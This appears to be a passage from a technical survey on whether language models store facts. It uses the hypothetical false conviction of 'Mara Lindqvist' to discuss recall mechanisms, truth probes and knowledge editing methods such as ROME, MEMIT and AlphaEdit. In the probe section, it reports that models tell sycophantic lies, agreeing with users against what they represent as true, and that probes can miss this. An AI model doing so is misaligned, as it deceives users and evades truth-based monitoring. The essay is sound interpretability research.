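In models of this type, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the same text comes before both, the activations at "Mara Lindqvist" are therefore identical in "Mara Lindqvist, the accountant" and "Mara Lindqvist, the dentist". The model can only distinguish the two women at later tokens. This may be one way a model comes to attribute the dentist's criminal conviction to the accountant.

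The same restriction helps explain the reversal curse. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, point out that an ordinary model looks up a fact from its subject and has no equivalent way to look it up from its object. If a user asks whom the court convicted in the 2019 trial, the question doesn't contain Lindqvist's name, so the model has no position at which to gather Lindqvist's attributes. Diffusion language models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In the two that Guo and colleagues studied, the first layer already mixes the wording of the question into the position of whichever name is visible, and the model can look up the fact from either the subject or the object.

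Recent work suggests that factual recall is less orderly than the standard pathway implies. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers have to process a name before the model can answer. For example, in the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the activations for Merkel's name at selected layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed those layers to process Merkel's name.

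The researchers tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. For about 80% of facts, the researchers also found an alternative set of layers, usually deeper in the network, that was enough to produce the answer. They are unsure whether the models normally use these alternatives. Still, they call the common view that facts are stored in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading".

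The pathway also varies between models and names. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traced recall mainly to early feed-forward networks in GPT-type models but to early attention in most Qwen models. When a name was one token long, recall concentrated on the word after it.

Context can also determine which fact a model recalls. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined questions whose answer depends on the year. In four models, the date influenced the answer both through the last token of the name and through a direct route to the final position. The paper therefore treats recall as a choice among competing facts. If recall also works this way for Lindqvist, a model might have learned both that she was a witness and that the court convicted her, and the rest of the prompt could determine which claim it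 makes.

These findings rule out a single record in one place, but the model could still store the fact, because the lasting state behind a claim may be spread over many layers. That state would also be hard to identify by reading words from the activations at Lindqvist's name. "Fraud" and "trial" would be reasonable associations for a prosecution witness, so finding them would not show that the model had learned of a conviction.

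### Signals for known and unknown names

Models also compute something like a judgement of whether they have any facts about a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it with a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that researchers can study each feature separately.

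Researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted something as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. At the last token of a name, they found some features that were active almost only for known things and others that were active almost only for unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented "20 Angry Men".

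These features affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of the smallest model declined almost every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but reduced refusals only slightly on average. The effects were weaker in the two larger models tested.

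Part of the explanation is that the attention components that extract attributes attend more to names the model recognises. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names, so the model retrieved less about them.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default because a group of features that promote "I can't answer" is active for almost any question. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known entities suppress that group, and the model answers. When a user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the group stays active and the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude replied, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

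### A confident invention with no stored falsehood

The same thing can happen without anyone interfering. If Claude recognises a name but has learned little else about the person, the "known" features may still switch off the default refusal, and Claude then produces a plausible answer. In one traced case, Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

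Lindqvist could easily be in this position. Suppose a few trial reports in the training text mentioned her name, but the model retained almost nothing about her part in the trial. A user asks what the court decided in her case. Her name is familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal to answer, the question presupposes a verdict, and "convicted" is a likely word in a sentence about a fraud trial. The model would then state confidently that the court convicted her, even though it had stored no such claim.

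Repeating the answer would not show otherwise either. Claude gave the chess answer consistently, although Batkin does not exist and Claude could not have learned anything about him. If one guess is much more probable than the rest, a model will make it nearly every time.

A researcher could test this explanation by inventing several names, strengthening the "known" signal for each, and asking the same question about the trial. If the model's answers described all of these people as convicted, guessing would be enough to explain its claim about Lindqvist. If they described only Lindqvist that way, the model would be more likely to have learned something specific about her.

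The remedy would also differ. As with Adam Kalai's birthday, the developer would have to supply the missing fact or make the model decline to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" signal for her name would be too broad a correction, because the model might then also refuse to say that she is an accountant.

These experiments provide only limited evidence. Researchers often had to push the features in Claude far beyond their normal levels to change an answer, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also sorted names by whether the model answered questions about them correctly, so a person would count as unknown if the model had learned several falsehoods about them.

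### How a truth probe works

The "known" signal concerns a name, whereas a truth probe concerns a whole statement. The usual kind takes the activations $h_1, \dots, h_d$ at the end of a statement, multiplies each by a number, adds the results and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1h_1 + \dots + w_dh_d)}}$$

The numbers $w_1, \dots, w_d$ and $b$ are part of the probe, not the language model. As a toy example, take two activations, 2 and 1, with $w_1 = 1.5$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = -0.5$. The sum is 1.5 and $p$ is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as probably true. The $w$ values together define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

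To train a probe, researchers run the model on statements labelled true or false, record the activations and, leaving the model unchanged, adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. They usually add a penalty for large values of $w$, because with thousands of activations and only hundreds of statements, the probe can otherwise fit chance patterns in the training set.

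The researchers then test the probe on statements it was not trained on, preferably about other subjects. A common measure is how often the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

### What probes may be tracking instead

A probe can pass such a test and still respond to something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two early methods and found that both failed to generalize even in simple ways. Azaria and Mitchell had trained a classifier on labelled statements. Burns and colleagues had avoided labels by using pairs that consist of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. Their probe minimises the average over all pairs of

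$$\big[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is small when the two values add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that always assigns 1 to the true statement and 0 to the false one meets both conditions perfectly.

But so does a probe for any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the method therefore cannot guarantee it has found truth, even if the model has beliefs. For example, a probe might track which of two statements a newspaper would be more likely to print. It would be right about most well-known facts, but it might score "the court convicted Lindqvist" higher than "the court did not convict Lindqvist" because newspapers seldom report that a witness was not convicted. Labelling the statements as true or false reduces this problem but does not remove it.

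In a partial reply, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a probe works on one subject and fails on another, the model may still have a general truth direction that the probe missed. The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and statements covering five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes for any one kind worked well on the others.

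The same probes did little better than chance, at about 55%, on sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. But a single probe trained on all the kinds of statement did well on each kind, including sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that some truth directions are general, others are specific to a subject, and many fall in between.

This matters if a user tells the model that Lindqvist went to prison and it agrees. The model may represent the claim as false but still repeat it to please the user, and a probe trained only on plain facts could miss this. The problem seems to get worse in posttraining. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for other kinds of truth ranked sycophantic cases correctly 74% of the time, compared with 62% in the chat version.

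Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. Pushing the activations along a subject-specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while pushing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may therefore hardly rely on the general direction, even though researchers can read it. That would make it a weak candidate for a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use.

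Another difficulty is that an ordinary probe has to place every statement somewhere between true and false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) propose a probe that can also label a statement as neither. This seems a clear improvement for claims about an obscure accountant like Lindqvist. A two-way probe would score the claim about him even if the model had learned nothing relevant, and a middling score could easily be mistaken for weak belief.

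### Played roles and held beliefs

Chatbots can state a falsehood because they are playing a character who would believe it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character also changes what a model represents as true. They used 15 historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

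For each persona, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have accepted. One of Darwin's was that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They compared these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If training merely made the model more credulous, a probe should score both sets as truer than it did before training.

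The researchers induced the personas in several ways, two of which matter most here. In persona finetuning, they trained the model on 300 questions answered in character. In character training, which was more thorough, they wrote a short description of the persona's voice and world view, trained the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trained it further on the character's reflections about itself.

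They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. Because training can shift the truth direction, they fitted a new probe to each retrained model and put all the scores on a common scale. If $s(x)$ is the probe's raw score for a statement, and $\mu_F$ and $\mu_T$ are the average scores for false and true statements, the calibrated score is

$$c(x) = \frac{s(x)-\mu_F}{\mu_T-\mu_F}.$$

A calibrated score of 0 is therefore typical of statements the model represents as false, and a score of 1 is typical of statements it represents as true. The calibrated lift is the average calibrated score of the persona's false beliefs after training minus their average before training. For example, if $\mu_F$ is −2, $\mu_T$ is 2, and a claim's raw score rises from −1 to −0.8, its calibrated score rises from 0.25 to 0.30, a lift of 0.05.

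Sturgeon and colleagues also tested the model's behaviour. They had it assert one of the false beliefs, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it defended the claim. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it.

| Training | Model | Calibrated lift | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
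| Persona finetuning | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Persona finetuning | Qwen3 8B | 0.04 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Character training | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Character training | Qwen3 8B | 0.089 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

After persona finetuning, Llama identified itself as the character in 98% of answers to questions about its identity. Yet it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, and the probe scores hardly moved. It defended 65% of the statements that were true both in the character's time and today, so it was not just giving in to every challenge. It often retracted a false belief while continuing to speak as the character, which looks much more like playing a role than holding a belief.

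Character training had a deeper effect, though its size is uncertain. Sturgeon and colleagues report 0.124 as Llama's lift in one place and as the gap between the accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 30 in another. At layer 56, that gap was 0.201. The choice of layer matters because the probes were trained on plain text and then applied to text in a chat format. In a check on Llama, the probe handled this change well at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The gap was still positive for all 15 personas at both layer 30 and layer 56.

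Even the larger figure falls far short of a move into the true region. A model can therefore defend a claim most of the time after only a modest change in how it represents the claim. The researchers found a different pattern in models that harmful training data had made broadly misaligned. A Llama model of this kind defended 56% of the false statements in a separate test set, slightly less than after character training, but denials and endorsements of historical atrocities had a lift of 0.28. Behaviour and probe scores are only loosely related. The persona-finetuned models defended statements with fairly low probe scores about 7% of the time, compared with 27% for statements with fairly high scores.

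The two measurements together distinguish a role from a belief better than either does alone. If the Assistant said that the court convicted Lindqvist but withdrew the claim when first challenged, and the model represented the claim as false throughout, it would be misleading to say that the model believed it. The case for belief would be stronger if the model defended the claim, reasoned from it and represented it as true.

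But the experiment concerned world views, not facts about individuals. Modern models were trained on a great deal of text explaining that there is no luminiferous aether, so a model playing Darwin has a well-supported alternative to return to. It may have no such alternative to a false claim about Lindqvist. With so little to contradict the claim, even light training could change how the model represents it, or the model might have no settled representation of her role in the trial to begin with.

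### What a probe could show about Lindqvist

A researcher could train a probe on well-documented court cases, then use it to score the statement "the court convicted Mara Lindqvist" and its explicit denial. The researcher could also score the same two statements about invented people and about witnesses from other fraud trials.

If the claim about Lindqvist scored close to 1, its denial close to 0, and the comparison names showed no such difference, that would be good evidence that the model represents her conviction as true. If the same claim about the invented people scored just as high, the probe would probably be responding to how plausible the sentence sounds. The comparison is necessary because plausible falsehoods can score well above 0 even before training. In Llama, the false beliefs of the historical personas averaged 0.43 after persona finetuning, and only 0.05 of that was due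 to the training.

Such a result would not show where the model stores the claim. A probe that succeeds at layer 56 may be reading something much earlier layers computed, and Hochman and colleagues' results suggest that those computations are spread out and partly duplicated. So the layer where a probe works best may not be the one a developer should change.

The probe also would not show whether a correction would succeed, because a claim may be easier to correct in one model than in another with the same score. To find out, a developer has to attempt the correction and test the model again, preferably with a newly trained probe, since the attempt may have shifted the truth direction as well as the model's representation of the claim.

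## Experiments that edit one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing tests whether a model stores a claim by changing the weights that seem to carry it and checking what else changes. This is more direct than probing, which reads a model's activations without changing the model. The best-known editing methods treat part of the network as a memory.

### Layers as a key-value memory

A feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the activations at a token into a vector called the key, $k$. The second, $W$, turns the key into another vector, the value $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the token's activations. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed that at the last token of a name, the key identifies the subject and the value carries what the model recalls about it. For Mara Lindqvist,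 the key at "qvist" would identify her, and the value might carry "accountant", "trial" and "convicted". One matrix can hold many such pairs if it maps each key to roughly the right value.

They used causal tracing to find the layers that matter. They took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, such as one asking for the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the tokens of the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time. At the last token of the name, this recovered 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points at that token, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about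 a subject.

### The ROME update

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes $W$ in one of these layers:

1. Choose the key. Run the model on the name after 50 short random texts and average the keys at the name's last token. Call the result $k_*$.
2. Choose the value. With the weights fixed, search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict the new answer when the layer outputs $v_*$ at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Mara Lindqvist is a", so that the edit does not alter its whole picture of her.
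3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The third step has an exact solution. Let $K$ hold the existing keys as columns, let $C = KK^\top$, and let $r = v_* - Wk_*$ be the gap between the desired value and the current one. If $W$ already fits the existing pairs as well as a matrix can, in the least-squares sense, then adding a change $\Delta$ raises its squared error by exactly $\lVert \Delta K \rVert^2$. So the task is to

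$$\text{minimise } \lVert \Delta K \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta k_* = r.$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\Lambda$, and the constraint then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The layer's output for any other key $k$ changes by

$$\Delta k = \alpha(k)\, r, \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

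Guo and colleagues call $\alpha(k)$ the trigger strength. It is the fraction of the edit that a given key receives. The keys from a model's training are not available, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

### The same calculation in two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each and $C$ is the identity matrix, which also makes $\Delta$ the smallest possible change to $W$ itself. Lindqvist's key is $(1,0)$. Her current value is $(0,1)$, which leads the model to write "convicted", and the value for "witness" would be $(1,0)$. Then $r = (1,-1)$ and

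$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Her own key receives the full change. A related key, $(0.8, 0.6)$, receives 0.8 of it, or $(0.8, -0.8)$, and a perpendicular key, $(0,1)$, receives none.

If the model produces the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ when a user writes "Ms M. Lindqvist", 0.8 of the correction reaches that wording too, which is called generalization. If the same key instead belongs to another person, a Marta Lindqvist whom a court did convict, the edit moves the model's answer about her most of the way towards "witness", which is called spillover. The formula contains only keys, so the edit can separate two people only as far as the model's keys separate them. *ALOE* (2026) calls this the address problem, as distinct from the write problem of choosing what to add.

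The problem is worse with an exact namesake. When the same text comes before the name, the accountant and the dentist have the same key, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the correction applies fully to the dentist. "Mara Holm" and "the firm's finance director" probably produce quite different keys, so the correction has little effect on them. A ROME edit could therefore clear the dentist of her real conviction and leave the false one attached to "Mara Holm".

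Real models separate ordinary cases better than the example suggests. In a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues measured an average trigger strength of about 0.61 for paraphrases and 0.03 for questions about other subjects. Questions about someone with the same name would be a much harder test.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a method for many facts, MEMIT. It minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the corresponding gaps as the columns of $R$, the change is

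$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is an estimate of $C$ multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old pairs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference between the two objectives: ROME requires the new key to give exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts an approximate match. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers (six in the model GPT-J), each of which makes up part of the remaining gap.

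*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds stricter protection by allowing only changes that don't affect keys whose outputs should stay the same. It projects each change onto the null space of those keys, meaning the directions perpendicular to all of them.

To apply MEMIT to the two-dimensional example, we take $C_0$ to be the identity and ignore the spreading over layers. For the null-space rule, we protect the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ and still require the full change at $(1,0)$. The change must then be $r\,(1, -\tfrac{4}{3})$, where the second factor is a row vector.

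| Key | ROME | MEMIT, one layer | Null-space rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, the edited key | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |
| $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Protecting Marta Lindqvist at $(0.8, 0.6)$ works, but the correction no longer reaches any paraphrase with that key. The edit also causes larger changes elsewhere, including at a key that ROME did not affect. A real network has thousands of dimensions, so an editor has far more room to avoid such effects. But *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that null-space rules still leave too few directions free for effective editing, and it replaces the ban on changes in heavily used directions with a penalty.

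The effects also add up when a company makes successive corrections. In tests on long passages of text, models edited with any of the earlier methods that Liu and colleagues compared lost general abilities within 100 to 200 edits, while models edited with their own method stayed within 1–2% of the original model's performance on most tasks after 500. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that the number of edits that can be both local and general has a ceiling, which grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions. This argument depends on the assumption that the model packs many features into nearly perpendicular directions, and an editor could escape the ceiling by working with features that do not overlap. MEMIT has made 10,000 edits with a moderate loss of specificity, so the constants in the formula probably matter a good deal.

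### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues built a test set for ROME called CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Each record replaces a true answer with a false one to which the model initially gave a low probability. On this test set, the three standard measures compare probabilities:

- **Efficacy:** the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the original prompt.
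- **Generalization:** the same share on paraphrases of the prompt.
- **Specificity:** the share of prompts about related subjects on which the correct answer is still more probable than the newly inserted one.

The results for GPT-2 XL show why all three are necessary:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
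| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In one example, the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After finetuning with a limit on weight changes, the model described him as working on vaccines in one answer and as the discoverer of radium in another. An editing method called MEND also changed the field of an unrelated physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine. ROME changed Curie's field consistently and left Millikan's alone.

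MEMIT's advantage appears when there are many edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, its efficacy was 98.9%, its generalization 88.6% and its specificity 73.7%, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME scored about 50% on all three after 10,000 edits in a row.

These scores are lenient. A model that gives "witness" a probability of 2% and "convicted" 1% counts as a success, although it would usually write something else. Specificity here is measured on other subjects, so it can miss damage to other facts about the edited subject. According to *ALOE*, current editors do cause such damage. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* proposes an editing method that considers both the neighbouring facts that should change with the edit and those that should stay the same. After an edit to the president of the United States, the First Lady should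 change, but the capital and the currency should not. For Lindqvist, the facts that should stay the same would include her profession.

### Consequences and location

Two benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 showed that an edited model can answer paraphrased questions correctly and still get the consequences of the edit wrong. RippleEdits changes one fact and then tests related ones, as in the example of Prince's sibling. MQuAKE uses multi-hop questions, which combine an edited fact with others. For Lindqvist, such a question might be "Did the finance director of her firm serve a prison sentence?" The model must identify her before it can use the correction. Editing methods that produced the new answer to direct questions often failed on both benchmarks.

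Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. After a brief finetuning edit, Hase and colleagues' small model correctly answered only 1% of the dependent questions whose answers should have changed. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that a model with edited weights may answer correctly about "the president of the U.S." but wrongly about "the U.S. leader". Reverse questions are harder still, and Guo and colleagues report that published editors for ordinary language models improve accuracy on them by less than three percentage points. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that a fact and its reverse need separate edits. To correct the claim about Lindqvist, a developer would have to edit both what the model says about her and whom it names as the convicted person.

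*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) casts doubt on the reasoning behind ROME. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, which researchers chose from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. If ROME overwrites a stored record of a fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing finds that record. The paper tested this on individual facts and found that a fact's tracing result barely helped predict in which layer an edit to it would succeed.

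Meng and colleagues' evidence does not contradict this, because the best layers for editing can match the tracing results on average without matching them for each fact. Hochman and colleagues' later finding may explain the mismatch for individual facts. If recall usually involves several non-adjacent layers, and the network often has an alternative set, there may be no single best place to edit.

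### When the model has to choose

Most of these tests check a model's written answer to a question. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, examined how much the results depend on the way researchers check that answer. They edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, replacing the model's own answers with the correct ones.

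Many evaluations use a shortcut called teacher forcing, which gives the model the earlier words of the correct answer when testing each later word. If the answer is "prosecution witness", the test supplies "prosecution" and checks whether the model predicts "witness", even if the model would have started its answer differently. AlphaEdit scored 96.16% with teacher forcing but 78% when the model had to produce the whole answer itself. On Qwen2.5 7B, the drop was larger, from about 91% to 64%.

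Gu and colleagues then gave the edited Llama model a choice between its old answer and the new one:

| Editor | Earlier words supplied | Model writes whole answer | Picks new answer over old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

They use the term "surface compliance" for when a model writes the new answer but does not choose it. Edited models often returned to the old answer, mainly those edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit. Models edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer about as often as they wrote it. With UltraEdit, the model chose the new answer hardly more often than before editing. When a third option let the models say they were uncertain, those edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit picked it much more often than the unedited model did.

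AlphaEdit got a better result, but it shifted the probabilities of unrelated answers more than the other two editors did, and the model's scores on general benchmarks fell as edits accumulated. It also did poorly when Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models held edited claims.

Its edits were also easy to override from the prompt. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time. In Lindqvist's case, such a passage could be the badly written news report, retrieved by a search function. Part of the reason is that models generally rely on what the prompt contains. A passage supporting the correct answer led even the unedited model to choose that answer 88.5% of the time, more often than editing did.

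A second correction is less effective than the first. The researchers edited the same facts to false answers and then back to the correct ones. AlphaEdit's share of correct choices fell from 79.4% after the first round to 56.8% after the third. If a company first edited a model to say that the court had acquitted Lindqvist, and later learned that nobody had charged her, the second edit might be harder to make.

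### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for what ROME and MEMIT edits have in common. They trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix, on thousands of separately edited matrices. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one again, while removing few weights and keeping the model's general behaviour close to the original.

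The mask for ROME edits to GPT-2 XL removed 10% of the weights in the edited layer and reversed 82% of 1,700 edits it had not been trained on. Across three models and both editors, masks that removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the edited layer reversed 68% to 82% of unseen edits. In 60% to 78% of these tests, the model's most probable answer was again the one it had given before editing. The ROME masks also worked on ten kinds of fact left out of training, reversing 77% of those edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in a Llama model.

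Holmov and colleagues traced how each layer contributed to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the new answer 35 times as strong as the normal contribution to the old one. Attention in later layers picked up this signal and passed it on, while the later feed-forward networks behaved much as before. The mask removed the surge in attention. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, so that ROME could not use those weights, its success rate dropped from 98% to 38%.

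They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. The edit adds a signal strong enough to outweigh the old answer, but the model can still produce that answer once the signal is gone. This would also explain why the model's answers about the fact's consequences don't change, since other questions may still lead it to the old fact.

Part of this conclusion follows from the algebra, because ROME adds $\Delta$ to $W$, and anyone who knows $\Delta$ can subtract it to recover the original model exactly. The mask is more informative because it reverses edits without information about the particular facts. The old answers must therefore come from what remains in the network. But the claim that the shared mechanism is necessary is too strong, since 38% of edits still succeeded without it. The surge was also much clearer in GPT-2 XL than in the Llama model. Holmov and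 colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, the only editor in Gu and colleagues' comparison that did well in the forced choice, so it is unclear whether its edits work the same way.

### No stored fact, or a store that the tools miss

These results allow two different conclusions about stored facts. If ROME overwrote a record of the old fact, the fact's consequences should change too, causal tracing should identify the best layer to edit, and the old answer should be gone. None of this happens reliably. One possible conclusion is that the stored-fact view is wrong, and that a model has only many separate tendencies to produce certain words in certain contexts. An edit would then add one more tendency, and there would be no reason to expect the others to change.

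The alternative is that models do store facts, but current tools fail to find where. Holmov and colleagues' experiment favours this view, because if an old answer returns after an edit seemed to replace it, something lasting in the weights must still encode it.

Guo and colleagues also found that in diffusion models, different questions about one fact produce a range of keys, and that a standard edit covers only a small part of this range. Their editor searches for one value that works for many versions of a sentence, each with different words hidden, and writes it to the average of the corresponding keys. On the CounterFact test, this raised accuracy on paraphrases from 72% to 99% in one model and from 54% to 68% in another, with little loss of accuracy on questions about other subjects.

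Their results on reverse questions are less favourable to the idea of a single store. After the researchers edited a fact in the forward direction, accuracy on reverse questions stayed at about 20% to 22%. When they also wrote the reverse direction into the weights, using many versions of each sentence, accuracy rose to 63% and 84%. The broader edit improved answers to reverse questions only because it included a second entry. Diffusion models access facts differently from the models behind most chatbots.

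The second view seems better supported, provided a store does not have to be one record in one place. A fact could be spread over several layers and entries and still be a lasting cause of many answers. A good test would be to edit as many of these entries as possible, without training the model on any of the consequences, and then ask about the consequences. If those answers changed, the entries would be a common cause; otherwise, the model would probably have learned each consequence separately.

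### What an edit could do for Lindqvist

With current tools, both views lead to much the same prediction for Lindqvist. A ROME edit would probably make the model call her a witness when asked directly or in most paraphrases of the question, but it might well leave the treasurer ranking, the supposed prison sentence and the answer to "whom did the court convict?" unchanged. Meng and colleagues warn that after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts with no basis in evidence. It might, for example, invent what Lindqvist said in court.

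The two views differ on what the developer should do next. If there is no store, the developer has to correct each use of the claim separately and can never be sure of having found them all. If the store exists but the edit missed it, the false claim is still in the model, and a broader edit might remove it.

The second possibility also makes the claim more likely to come back. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that a ROME edit leaves a simple mathematical pattern in the weights, which can reveal the edited layer. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) presents a method intended to undo chosen edits while preserving others. These methods could help remove malicious edits, but if a model's weights are public, someone could also use them to remove a legitimate correction.

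If the model was only guessing about Lindqvist's role, there would be no old fact to suppress, and undoing the edit would return the model to its guess.

It is hard to say how far these success rates would apply to her. Holmov and colleagues ran all their main tests on CounterFact, whose edits insert falsehoods. The facts they suppressed were true, and many other things the model had learned probably supported them. A false claim from one bad news report would have less support, so it might be easier to remove. But Hase and colleagues cite evidence that correcting a model's mistake is harder than inserting a falsehood.

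Gu and colleagues' experiment is closer to Lindqvist's situation because it replaces wrong answers with right ones. But its questions have short, definite answers, such as the name of the astronomer who discovered an asteroid. Lindqvist needs the model to stop asserting a conviction that never happened, and there is no obvious way to specify that change for an editor that works by replacing one answer with another.

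## Experiments that correct a model with text

A developer can also correct a model's mistake about Mara Lindqvist with text, without deciding which weights to change. The correction can go into the prompt or into documents for further training. An early experiment with invented people suggests that training on a single accurate document is unlikely to be enough.

### Making a new fact usable

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on biographies of invented people that included details such as their birthplace, university and employer. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When the training text contained only one biography of each person, the models could recite it but answered few questions correctly. When it contained several biographies of each person, with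 the same facts reworded and reordered, the models answered most questions correctly. So a model trained a thousand times on one corrective article about Lindqvist might be able to reproduce the article and still give the old answer.

In later work, Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents about a false claim and varied how many different prompts they used to generate the documents. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. The variety of documents made little difference to how the models answered direct questions, but models trained on a wider range used the claim much more in related tasks.

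Another approach is to make the model practise using the new fact. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, give the example of an invented chief executive of McDonald's, Robert Sterling. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes a background story, which explains how Sterling got the job and connects this to known facts.
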